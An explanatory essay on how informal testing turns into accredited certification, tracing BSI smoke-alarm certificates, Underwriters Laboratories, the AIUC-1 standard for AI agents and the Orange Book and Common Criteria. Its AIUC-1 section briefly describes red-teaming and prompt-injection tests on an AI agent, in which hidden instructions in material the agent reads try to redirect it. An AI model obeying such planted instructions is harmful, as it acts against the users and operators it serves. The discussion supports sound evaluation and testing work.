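# How voluntary industry testing practices become accredited certification standards

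## Tests, standards, certificates and accreditation

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard, which is a published document of requirements or test methods. In accreditation, an authoritative body confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for named tasks. Many schemes that now include both began as tests that an insurer, a trade association or a single company devised for its own purposes, as Underwriters Laboratories did for American fire insurers.

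Tests of AI models are mostly at that early stage. In the United States, policymakers, companies and campaigners are calling for outsiders to do more of the testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the resulting bills, executive actions and industry plans. To become certification, such testing would need parts that older schemes already have. The paperwork for a household alarm shows most of them.

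### One alarm and its paperwork

The Ei3030 is a mains-powered alarm for smoke, heat and carbon monoxide. *BS EN 14604*, an entry in the British building-product catalogue NBS Source, lists it as one of 19 products under certificate KM 522831. The certificate covers smoke alarms under the European standard EN 14604, published in Britain as BS EN 14604. BSI, the British standards and certification company, first issued the certificate in May 2008 and last reissued it in December 2024. It expires in November 2027.

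The Ei3030 alarm needs a second certificate for its carbon monoxide function. BSI's *Kitemark™ Certificate* (2024) for that function, number KM 86596, mostly lists the models that may carry the Kitemark, BSI's certification mark. The Ei3030 is on the list for homes but not the one for caravans and boats, which comes under a separate part of the standard and includes only battery-powered models. An Ei3030 fitted in a boat is therefore a certified alarm installed outside the certificate's scope, meaning the exact products, configurations, sites or processes to which the certificate applies. Buyers can look this up because BSI requires the certificate number beside the Kitemark on every branded product.

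A product certificate is based on a laboratory report. The international vocabulary for this field is ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object "according to a procedure". For an alarm, the procedure is the test method in the standard. The laboratory works through it clause by clause and records a verdict on each. The results apply to the units tested and do not show whether later units from the production line will behave the same way.

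Some certifiers print the test report numbers on the certificate. Intertek, another testing and certification company, printed two on a certificate for combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. BSI prints none on certificate KM 86596, so a member of the public can trace the alarm to its certificate but not to the test reports.

Laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, which sets requirements for staff competence, calibrated equipment, sound methods, measurement uncertainty and impartiality. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits BSI's own laboratory to the 2017 edition (*Schedule of Accreditation*, 2024).

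After the laboratory tests a product, the certifier reviews whether the samples and results are adequate, decides whether the product meets the requirements, and issues a statement of that decision. It then repeats checks to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance. Intertek's certificate, for example, belongs to a scheme type in which the certifier also examines production and keeps checking after the first test, so the certificate can cover more than the units tested. Product certifiers work to ISO/IEC 17065. UKAS was still accrediting them to the 2012 edition in June 2026, but a replacement is close, as DIN (2026), the German standards body, put the final draft out for comment until 28 October.

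Certifiers of management systems follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and audit how an organisation runs its processes. A factory can therefore hold a valid quality-management certificate and still ship an alarm that fails EN 14604. This matters for AI because ISO/IEC 42001, to which AI companies can already be certified, is a management-system standard.

Certifiers are themselves assessed by an accreditation body, which for BSI is UKAS. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI as a product certifier is 58 pages long and in its 248th issue. It covers smoke alarms to BS EN 14604, along with manhole covers, condoms and riding helmets. The schedule is this long because UKAS confirms BSI's competence separately for each standard, and sometimes for only part of one. For one standard on gas fire-extinguishing systems, the entry includes fire testing and checks on the design process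 but excludes installation and maintenance. BSI can add a revised standard by itself if the technical and competence requirements stay the same, or a new standard that is technically equivalent to one already on the schedule. This flexibility would probably be less useful to an AI scheme, since a new version of an AI test is often a different test.

Accreditation bodies work to ISO/IEC 17011, and UKAS describes how other accreditation bodies check them against it through peer evaluation. No higher body oversees the peers. An accreditation body's authority can come from government but also, according to ISO/IEC, from contracts, scheme owners or simply market acceptance.

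### Recognition across borders

A British certificate is of little use abroad unless foreign buyers and regulators trust UKAS. Until the end of 2025, two associations arranged that trust, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), mainly for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for certifiers. They decided to merge in October 2019 and legally established their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), in October 2024, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. Global ACI replaced both on 1 January 2026, but many laws, contracts and scheme rules still refer to ILAC and IAF. The merger took more than six years, although in almost every country the same accreditation bodies already accredited both laboratories and certifiers.

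ILAC and IAF still exist mainly to protect their marks, which accreditation bodies may use during a transition that should end on 1 January 2029. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators, has a model clause for laws and contracts being drafted now. The clause requires results from bodies whose accreditor has signed Global ACI's recognition arrangement, "for the relevant standard and scope". Without that final phrase, the clause would also allow a certifier accredited for something else.

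European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* lists 126 full members and six regional groups in Global ACI in January 2026. Peers re-examine the European group every four years. Members were still transferring well into the year, and Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, joined only in September (Global ACI, 2026). The arrangement covers eleven kinds of assessor, including testing laboratories, product certifiers, management-system certifiers and biobanks. AI has no category of its own and may not need one, since an organisation that tests models could apply as a testing laboratory.

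Recognition delivers less than European Accreditation's slogan for the arrangement, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!", suggests. IAF distinguished certificates that are "equally reliable", because the certifiers meet the same standard for certifiers, from certificates that are "equivalent", because the certified products or systems also meet the same standard. Accreditation cannot supply that shared standard for products or systems. If accredited bodies in two countries certified AI models, one by testing whether they leak personal data and the other by testing whether they help with cyberattacks, the certificates could be equally reliable even though the tests have almost nothing in common.

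### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the product or is itself being assessed. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a purchaser, a consumer group, or a regulator acting to protect the public. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

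An assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the provider's behalf and under its control. A security firm that attacks a model to the developer's brief, with the developer deciding what to examine and what to publish, therefore seems to be doing a first-party assessment. A certifier can depend on its clients' fees and still be a third party, because ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and do not mention fees.

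People in AI policy use the term more loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology uses "third-party assessment" for a variety of arrangements in which outside parties assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Some of these would be first-party in ISO/IEC's sense, and a regulator's own tests would be second-party. That doesn't make them worse assessments, and a regulator may well be a tougher examiner than a certifier. But a law that requires "third-party assessment" without defining it leaves open which of these kinds will be carried out.

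The ISO/IEC vocabulary has different words for the statements issued after an assessment. A first party's statement that it meets the requirements is a declaration. A third party's statement is a certification, or an accreditation if the body being assessed is itself an assessor. The vocabulary has no word for a second party's statement.

### What else looks like a certificate

Customers see many documents and badges that resemble an accredited certificate. The most confusing term is "attestation", which ISO/IEC use for issuing any statement of conformity, whereas accountants use it for an engagement in which they give an opinion on claims by a company's management. Cloud-computing firms commission accountants' attestation reports on their security controls, usually called SOC 2 reports. These give the reader an opinion, and often a list of tests and exceptions to weigh, rather than the pass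 that a certificate gives.

| | Who issues it | Against what | Who checks the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited certificate | A third-party certifier | A standard, within a stated scope and period | An accreditation body |
| Attestation report | Usually an accounting firm | Criteria applied to management's claims | The accounting profession's own oversight |
| Consumer rating | A consumer group or magazine | The rater's own scoring method | Usually nobody |
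| Self-awarded trustmark | The seller | Whatever the seller chooses | Nobody |

A consumer rating has one advantage over the other three, which is that the rater can choose the products and buy them in a shop, so the maker has no say in which unit is tested. A trustmark is any seal that a seller shows to customers, including the Kitemark. The Kitemark differs from a shield that a web shop has drawn for itself because it is backed by a standard, a certifier and a UKAS schedule. A certifier can also issue certificates without any accreditation, or outside the scope of its accreditation, and the only way to find out is to check the schedule. Even a fully accredited certificate is only an assurance, and ISO/IEC note that it does not by itself give the holder's customers any contractual or legal guarantee.

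### What AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and they produce numbers for comparing models. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a system misbehave, for instance by getting it to give instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. Capability tests measure whether a model can do a particular task, often a dangerous one such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, when it has suitable tools and enough time. When developers release a model, they publish a selection of their results in a report, often called a "system card". Such a report is close to a first-party declaration of conformity, but there is usually no agreed requirement to conform to. The tests themselves are also less sound than those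 for smoke alarms, whose purpose nobody disputes. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and adds that assessors struggle to foresee how people will use a system and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

### The steps from a test to a certificate

Early in 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government unit, asked experts in fields such as cybersecurity, aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices what makes certification work. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature, and that principles, standards and assessment techniques had to develop first. Interviews are weaker evidence than dated histories, but the finding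 fits the alarm example, since BSI could not certify anything to EN 14604 until that standard had been written. CDEI still wanted discussion of AI certification to start early, so that the standards and the certificates would fit each other.

An informal test must go through nine steps before a certificate based on it is worth much. The order is approximate, and a scheme may have to return to an earlier step.

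1. Choose the failures to test for. A smoke alarm can stay silent in a fire or go off at every slice of toast, and somebody has to decide which of these counts and how much.
2. Write the criteria so that two laboratories that read them run the same test.
3. Make the measurement repeatable, with a known uncertainty and a decision rule for results near the pass mark.
4. Find an owner to develop and maintain the scheme. It can be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself.
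5. Accredit the assessors, for these tests in particular.
6. Attach consequences, so that a company without the certificate loses a sale, an insurance policy or permission to operate.
7. Keep the assessors honest when their income comes from the companies they judge.
8. State the limits, as BSI does by keeping the Ei3030 off the list for boats.
9. Stay current, through expiry dates and surveillance, and by revising the standard when the product or the danger changes.

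## Choosing the failures to test for: electrical safety and insurers

Fire insurers chose the first failures that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tested for, because they were paying for the fires. The World's Columbian Exposition, held in Chicago in 1893, was lit by electricity on a scale that few insurers had ever had to price. William Henry Merrill Jr., an electrical engineer in his mid-twenties, inspected the wiring. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, much of the equipment was new and untried, and could easily have shocked people or set buildings on fire. The wiring caused no big fires at the fair.

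Merrill then opened a small laboratory in downtown Chicago with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. The report was on non-combustible insulation, according to Zippia's *UL company history timeline*. That was a sensible place for insurers to start, because insulation that burns can spread fire from an overheated wire to the building.

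### From a test report to a label

UL published its first written standard nine years after its first report. In 1901 it gained a charter and a national sponsor, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, which was the insurers' trade association. The company history *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* describes the charter's purpose as testing appliances and making contracts with their manufacturers "respecting the recommendation thereof to insurance organizations". In 1903 the Board paid for a fireproof building, and UL began testing windows and doors in fires and published its first standard, which covered tin-clad fire doors and shutters.

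A tin-clad door has a wooden core wrapped in sheet metal. The metal keeps air from the wood, so the wood chars slowly, whereas a plain iron door can buckle and let the fire through. The sponsor paid for burnt warehouses whatever had started the fire, so a door standard made sense even though it had nothing to do with electricity. The standard was still active 120 years later, according to ULSE's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023).

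At the end of 1903, more than 600 people died in a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, whose playbills had called it "absolutely fireproof". UL helped with an investigation, and UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* credits the disaster with helping to inspire the UL label. By Zippia's dates, UL started a service for re-examining products in 1904, a label service for products that needed more frequent inspection in 1905, and the UL Mark in 1906, twelve years after its first test. Inspectors visited the factories, so the label covered ongoing production as well as the samples UL tested.

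Local governments gave the UL label much of its influence. Insurers, engineers and electricians agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, and American cities and states adopted it as law over the following decades. The code leaves the approval of equipment to the local authority, usually an electrical inspector. Inspectors could not run destructive tests themselves, so they looked for a label from a laboratory they trusted. No national law required a UL label, but a builder whose equipment lacked one could have trouble getting the power connected.

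### Why the insurers' route worked

Insurers learned from claims which faults burned buildings down, how often, and at what cost. An insurer with thousands of policies could see patterns that no single factory owner or wiring contractor could. It also had a reason to pay to find the causes, because a better fuse or fire door would reduce its losses. Insurers then used the results to charge more for buildings with known defects, which gave owners a reason to buy approved equipment.

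The charter already provided for contracts with manufacturers, who came to pay for the tests of their own products, so the insurers no longer paid for everything. By 1913 Merrill was saying that the Laboratories worked for manufacturers, buyers, users and property-owners, in a remark that UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019) reprints. He did not mention insurers, although they still had the most to lose from a lenient test. Because the insurers behind the laboratory had money at risk, a manufacturer's fee was less likely to buy a pass.

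Choosing failures from insurance claims identifies only harms that somebody has insured. A fire insurer, for example, pays for a burnt warehouse but not for the electrocution of a worker inside it. The method also needs a fairly steady stream of losses, because a failure that has never happened produces no claims, however bad it would be.

### One laboratory, then many

For most of the twentieth century UL had few serious rivals in testing American electrical goods, and federal rules then strengthened its position. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, and the agency quickly adopted codes that industry bodies had already written as its own rules. Its electrical rules required approval by a nationally recognised testing laboratory and named as examples UL and Factory Mutual, which belonged to a group of industrial fire insurers. The wording did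 not bar other laboratories, but OSHA had no procedure for recognising them, so in practice it accepted only those two.

The harm from this is easier to infer than to measure. A manufacturer that disliked UL's fee, waiting time or reading of a clause had almost no alternative, and UL had usually written the clause. A rival could run the same test just as well and still find few customers, because employers could not be sure that OSHA would accept the rival's label.

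MET Laboratories, a competitor in Baltimore, took OSHA to court. In 1988 the agency set up its Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory programme, which gave UL and Factory Mutual temporary recognition for five years and let others apply. In 1989 MET became the first new laboratory to gain recognition. An applicant must show that it can do the tests, inspects factory production, checks how its mark is used in the field, and is independent of the equipment's makers and sellers and of the employers who use it. OSHA recognises each laboratory for named test standards, much as UKAS does for BSI.

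Competition allowed more laboratories to run the tests but changed the tests themselves much less. Around twenty laboratories now hold OSHA's recognition, and a manufacturer can compare them on price and speed. It can also look for the most lenient one, which was hardly possible when UL was the only choice. But UL's competitors test many products to UL's own standards, so UL still has a large influence on which failures products are tested for.

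IAEI Magazine still described UL as a not-for-profit company on the centenary of its first standard. In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which joined the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. A separate non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), writes the standards and is the controlling shareholder of UL Solutions, so it benefits financially when more manufacturers pay UL Solutions for tests.

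### AIUC-1, an insurance start-up's standard for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying the insurers' route for AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) reports a raise of $40 million. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six domains. The table uses the requirements listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, and the last column shows where that list calls for outside testing at least every three months.

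| Domain | Examples of what the company must do | Quarterly outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limit the agent to data its task needs; keep one customer's data from another | None listed |
| Security | Run an adversarial testing programme; filter inputs in real time | None listed |
| Safety | Prevent harmful and out-of-scope outputs; flag risky ones for human review | Harmful, out-of-scope and other high-risk outputs |
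| Reliability | Prevent invented answers and unauthorised use of tools | Both |
| Accountability | Write failure plans; keep logs; vet AI suppliers | None listed |
| Society | "Implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse | None listed |

AIUC-1 has the lightest requirements in the domain with the worst possible outcomes. A company can apparently satisfy the controls on catastrophic misuse with a document, while an outsider must check every quarter whether its agent gives angry replies. For this reason, Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind the safety and society domains. The imbalance is to be expected in a standard written for companies that buy agents, because an angry reply to a customer is a problem for the buyer, whereas most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall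 on other people.

AIUC had no claims records like the fire insurers' to help it choose these failures. Its controls map to MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, two public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses. It also has a consortium of corporate security chiefs. Schellman, the first audit firm to join the scheme, reported more than 60 members in an announcement, and KPMG reported more than 250 in a later one. The list therefore seems to reflect known attacks and large customers' worries, which are reasonable places to start but don't show which failures cost the most.

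CFO Dive reports that KPMG's aIQ Capture agent went through more than 900 technical tests for its certificate. These included attempts to make it invent facts and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. They covered several kinds of failure, but even if all 900 had been independent attempts to trigger a single fault that appears once in 1,000 tries, the chance of missing it would have been about 41% (0.999 to the power of 900).

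An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months and stays valid only if technical testing is done at least every three months. CompliancePoint estimates that a company that already has AI governance may need only five to ten weeks to get certified. Not every control applies to every agent, and the company and its auditor use a questionnaire to set the scope. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit. A buyer would need to check that the certificate covers the agent, tools and model version on offer, just as a boat owner would need to check what the Ei3030 alarm's certificate covers.

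AIUC issues the certificates and runs the technical tests, while audit firms collect evidence and write the reports. Sensiba, which has provisional approval as an auditor, lists five others: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI also offers certification, on a page titled *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC accredits these auditors itself, with no outside body such as UKAS involved. BSI's name on a certificate is not evidence of outside accreditation, because UKAS accredits BSI separately for each standard. The lack of outside accreditation need not count heavily against a scheme launched in 2025, since UL had been testing for 94 years before OSHA had a way of recognising laboratories.

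AIUC also sells the insurance that its certificate makes available. Its founders argue that this keeps them strict, because they would lose money on a certified agent that failed. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The founders' argument holds to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. If other insurers carry most of the risk, they pay most of the claims while AIUC keeps the certification fees. UL's sponsor, by contrast, was an association of insurers who paid fire claims themselves.

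Bramwell (2026) reported on 19 October 2026, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that AIUC had partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the body behind SOC 2 reports. The partnership combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's general controls with an AIUC-1 assessment of its agents. The partners call this combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still a pilot. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy.

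The partnership could affect demand for AIUC-1 more than it affects the tests. Many corporate buyers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, and adding AIUC-1 to that request would take little effort. Purchasing departments could then create demand for AIUC-1, as local electrical inspectors did for the UL label. Like the inspectors, they can't run the tests themselves.

### Whether AI has the loss data

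According to Bolivar (2026), in *Insurance moves*, one in five insured customers has already filed an AI-related claim. If that is roughly right, AI losses are common enough to study. But to price a risk or choose a test, an insurer needs to know what went wrong, what it cost, and how many similar systems ran without trouble. The share of customers who have claimed doesn't provide any of this information. "AI-related" claims could also include losses from a fraudster cloning a director's voice, which don't help determine which agents should be certified.

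The claims are also scattered. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, finds that dedicated AI policies are becoming more common, but that much of the exposure is still spread across cyber, professional liability, directors' liability and traditional casualty policies. In Merrill's day, every company recorded a burnt warehouse as a fire claim, but if an AI agent leaks customer records, one insurer may record a cyber incident and another a professional error, and neither may note that an AI system was involved. Insurers would have to agree on how to classify AI losses before those losses could be added up across the industry.

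Some insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a broader clause in 2025 that excludes practically any use of AI from policies such as directors' and professional liability. These exclusions limit insurers' losses, but they also cut off the claims from which insurers would have learned which failures matter.

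Other insurers are adding AI cover explicitly. CFC, a specialist insurer, extended its intellectual property policy to AI in September 2026. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) describes this as the latest step in a rollout announced in June. Policies like this should eventually produce better data, since an insurer that names AI in the contract has a reason to record it in the claim, but they are only a few months old and can't show much yet.

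AIUC seems to be filling the gap with simulation. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman, includes a segment titled "Lloyd's of London & Synthetic Loss Data". Synthetic loss data are presumably estimates of what failures would cost, based on simulated attacks instead of paid claims. UL worked in the opposite order, using real fires to decide what to test. The danger is that the estimates will omit any failures the tests omit, with no real losses to correct them.

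Accumulating claims over time may not solve the problem for AI as it did for electricity. Fire doors changed slowly enough for decades of claims to remain useful, but a company may replace the model inside its AI agent several times before a lawsuit over the first version ends. One flaw in a popular model could also cause losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week. Fire insurers had seen simultaneous losses in the Chicago fire of 1871, but they could limit how many buildings they insured on one street. To do the same, an AI insurer would need to know which customers depend on the same model, including those that use it through another company's software.

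For now, the designers of an AI certificate will have to choose most of the failures to test for from incident reports, known attacks and expert judgement. The scheme could start collecting the missing evidence by requiring certificate holders to report failures in a common form that records the model version, the cause, the cost and the amount of use. Catastrophic misuse needs its own tests from the start, because there would be no claims to learn from until a catastrophe had happened.

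## Writing criteria that laboratories apply alike: computer security evaluation

After choosing which failures to test for, a scheme's designers have to describe the tests precisely enough that two laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same product. Governments have been trying to do this for computer security since about 1970. The United States wrote criteria for military computers, several European countries wrote a rival set, and the two sides then merged theirs into the Common Criteria, which are still in use. Evaluators and manufacturers argued over the wording throughout, and products were often out of date before they were certified.

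### From break-ins to written criteria

Computer security became a problem in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes how he and fellow trainees at a Californian research company wrote a program called CANCER, which took over the operating system and moved other users' programs around to make room for the trainees' own. The staff attributed it to college kids having fun.

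By the 1970s the US Air Force and others were using "tiger teams" to break into systems, and the teams nearly always succeeded. If a team failed, the manufacturer advertised it. But a new team could usually get in within a couple of weeks, even after the manufacturer had fixed every flaw earlier teams had found. A failed break-in therefore depended mainly on the team's time and imagination, and buyers could not use it to compare products that different teams had attacked.

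In 1967 the Department of Defense set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation to study how shared computers could protect secrets. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect classified information if all users had clearances and worked at guarded terminals, but not if uncleared users could connect over unprotected lines.

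Ware's group defined certification as measuring, testing and evaluating how well a system's security controls work. It wanted this done during design, again before an installation handled secrets, and then periodically and after any major change or failure. It wanted outsiders to do some of the tests, including unannounced break-in attempts where the information was sensitive enough. The group did not write the tests, which it found "difficult to define". Its certificates would also have covered a whole installation, including guards and procedures, so a buyer could have learned little from them about the same computer in another building.

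In 1972 an Air Force panel proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that would check every attempt to reach data, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. Evaluators could concentrate on that one part instead of the whole operating system. Later in the decade Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the plan from commissioning secure computers to rating those that companies already sold. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, could not establish exactly why, but notes that manufacturers disliked this less than building to government specifications. In 1981 the Defense Department opened a Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to rate computers free of charge.

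### The Orange Book

The people drafting the Center's criteria disagreed about how to structure them. Some wanted a list from which each manufacturer would pick the requirements that suited its product. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, argued for a few ranked classes, because procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs. Schell won, and the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, had the classes below. A product had to meet every requirement of a class to get that rating. The last column gives the number of evaluations that Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

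| Class | What it mainly added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class | Not listed |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Each user is individually accountable, through a log of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | Those rules cover everything users can reach, including hidden channels | 6 |
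| B3 | Security code kept separate and simple enough to analyse | 5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formally verified design | 4 |

Mandatory access controls, which begin at B1, came from the military handling of secrets. Someone with a Secret clearance cannot open a Top Secret file, and a program working on Top Secret data cannot write to a file that people with lower clearances can read. At C1 and C2, the owner of a file decides who may see it.

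The drafters presented a first version in May 1982 and planned to publish the final one that October. They received enough comments to fill file drawers, and published in August 1983. The criteria became an official Department of Defense standard after another 28 months of meetings with the armed services and intelligence agencies. The Center's managers froze the wording during that time to avoid reopening old arguments. Schaefer, who had become the Center's chief scientist, found it painful to defend criteria that he and his colleagues already knew were flawed.

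### Where the wording failed

An early draft of the criteria named existing products as examples of each class, including RACF, an IBM add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, for C2. The drafters later dropped the examples. In the best-known early result, RACF finished its evaluation in 1984 with only a C1. Schaefer, an insider, remembers that this was because IBM let customers switch off the audit log to gain speed. Lipner, also an insider, instead remembers discussions about whether a new file could contain leftover data from a deleted one. He found no available document that settles the question.

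Other disputes were about single words. The criteria for C2 required control over access to "named objects", such as files and programs. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and thought the meaning was obvious, but most of the evaluators had not helped write them. It was unclear, for example, whether a channel through which two running programs exchange messages was a named object. If it was, the manufacturer had to control and log its use, which could mean redesigning part of the operating system. In 1985 the Center opened an online forum where evaluators and manufacturers could discuss such questions, and by 2000 it had more than 2,500 entries.

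Asking the authors did not help much, because they often disagreed about what they had meant. So the Center began to issue formal interpretations and treat them like case law. Each one went through proposal, review, comment and revision, which took from weeks to years. Meanwhile, a manufacturer might have to choose between two designs without knowing which would pass. The interpretations also tended to add requirements instead of just clarifying old ones, which people at the Center called "criteria creep". By the mid-1980s, for example, evaluators wanted extensive design documents even for C2, where the Orange Book had asked for very little. Manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own programmers did not use.

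Schaefer regrets that the drafters treated the glossary as an afterthought and asked no procurement officers to review the wording. Both would have been easy to fix. Keeping the worked examples would probably have helped too, since IBM would have learned before the evaluation that the Center's idea of C2 differed from its own. But some of the trouble came from applying one text to very different machines, and better definitions could not have anticipated every design.

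### Why the Orange Book was abandoned

Few customers wanted what the Orange Book's higher rating classes offered. The book was mainly about preventing disclosure, but banks worried more about somebody altering a transaction than reading it. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) pointed out that a computer designed around commercial rules for keeping data correct might not qualify for a rating, and that if it did, it would get no credit for the extra protection.

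The secrecy rules caused trouble even in the armed forces. The Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a military message system and found the system almost unusable. An officer who has just read a secret message may need to send an unclassified reply, but the rules exist to stop that kind of downward flow. Designers had to exempt some programs from the rules, which weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation of a major manufacturer's system because it thought the market was too small.

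Evaluations also took so long that by the time a product had its rating, the manufacturer was often selling a version several maintenance releases newer. Some manufacturers gave up during the evaluation because the hardware had become obsolete. The Center created a programme for carrying ratings over to new versions, but only for the lower classes. When the National Research Council reviewed the scheme, no rated computer included networking software, and connecting one to a network voided its rating.

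Procurement did not create the demand it should have. A procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require class B2 because only one product had reached it, which would have made the requirement anticompetitive. Other buyers demanded A1 for rooms where everybody had a clearance. The NSA itself adopted a mail system that had been designed for A1 but never finished its evaluation, according to *TCSEC* by Smith (2013), one of the system's developers. Schaefer could not persuade the Center's own director to use the products on the Center's list.

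In the late 1980s the Center set a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy supported it by requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The effort succeeded, though a little late. Completed evaluations rose from three in 1989 to a peak of 17 in 1994, and agencies found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation. The ratings could still be very narrow. Schneier (2001) recalled in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that Windows NT received its C2 rating for a machine with no network connection and no removable disks.

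### The European criteria and the Common Criteria

The Center did not evaluate foreign manufacturers' products, which gave other countries a reason to write their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom circulated a joint draft of the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) in 1990 and issued a revised version in 1991. ITSEC separated what a product's security functions do from how much evidence there is that they work, which the Orange Book had combined in each class. Under ITSEC, a product could have modest functions and very strong evidence, or the reverse.

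The separation made room for products that the American ladder ignored, but it also made ratings harder to compare. Five general levels of function and six of evidence gave 30 possible combinations, before counting the optional extras. The National Research Council still favoured a looser structure like this one, while Schaefer continued to prefer the ladder because buyers could understand it. Manufacturers had a more practical problem, since they had to go through an American evaluation and then a European one.

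The Common Criteria replaced both sets in 1999 and are also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. By 2015, according to Lipner, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. The criteria are a catalogue of possible requirements, and an evaluation turns a selection of them into something a laboratory can check. Microsoft's Windows 2000 is a good example.

1. A group of buyers can write a *protection profile*, which sets out the requirements for a type of product. Windows 2000 used the NSA's Controlled Access Protection Profile, a descendant of class C2. It was meant for protection against "inadvertent or casual" attempts to breach security, as GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes it, and not for determined attackers.
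2. The vendor writes a *security target*, a document that lists the threats, the product's security functions and the level of assurance it is claiming. A vendor can do this without using any protection profile.
3. The security target also defines the *target of evaluation*, which is the exact thing under test. For Microsoft this was three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix.
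4. The vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. Microsoft's was run by the contractor SAIC. At the level Microsoft had chosen, a laboratory studies the design documents and part of the source code, repeats some of the vendor's tests, adds its own, and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with little skill or equipment could exploit.
5. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In the United States this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA manages. It certified Windows 2000 in October 2002, a year after Microsoft had started selling its successor, Windows XP.

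The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, which requires basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 with an added requirement for handling reported flaws. A higher level means that evaluators examined more evidence, not that the product has more security functions. Two firewalls can reach EAL4 even if their vendors claimed different functions. If the laboratory finds a flaw, the vendor may remove the affected function from the evaluation instead of fixing it, according to GAO. A buyer therefore has to read the security target to know which functions were evaluated.

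In the mid-2000s, an EAL2 evaluation in the United States cost roughly $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. An EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Before testing could start, vendors needed about six months on average to write the documents. A Cisco manager quoted in Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) thought the whole process should take no more than six months, and warned that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved.

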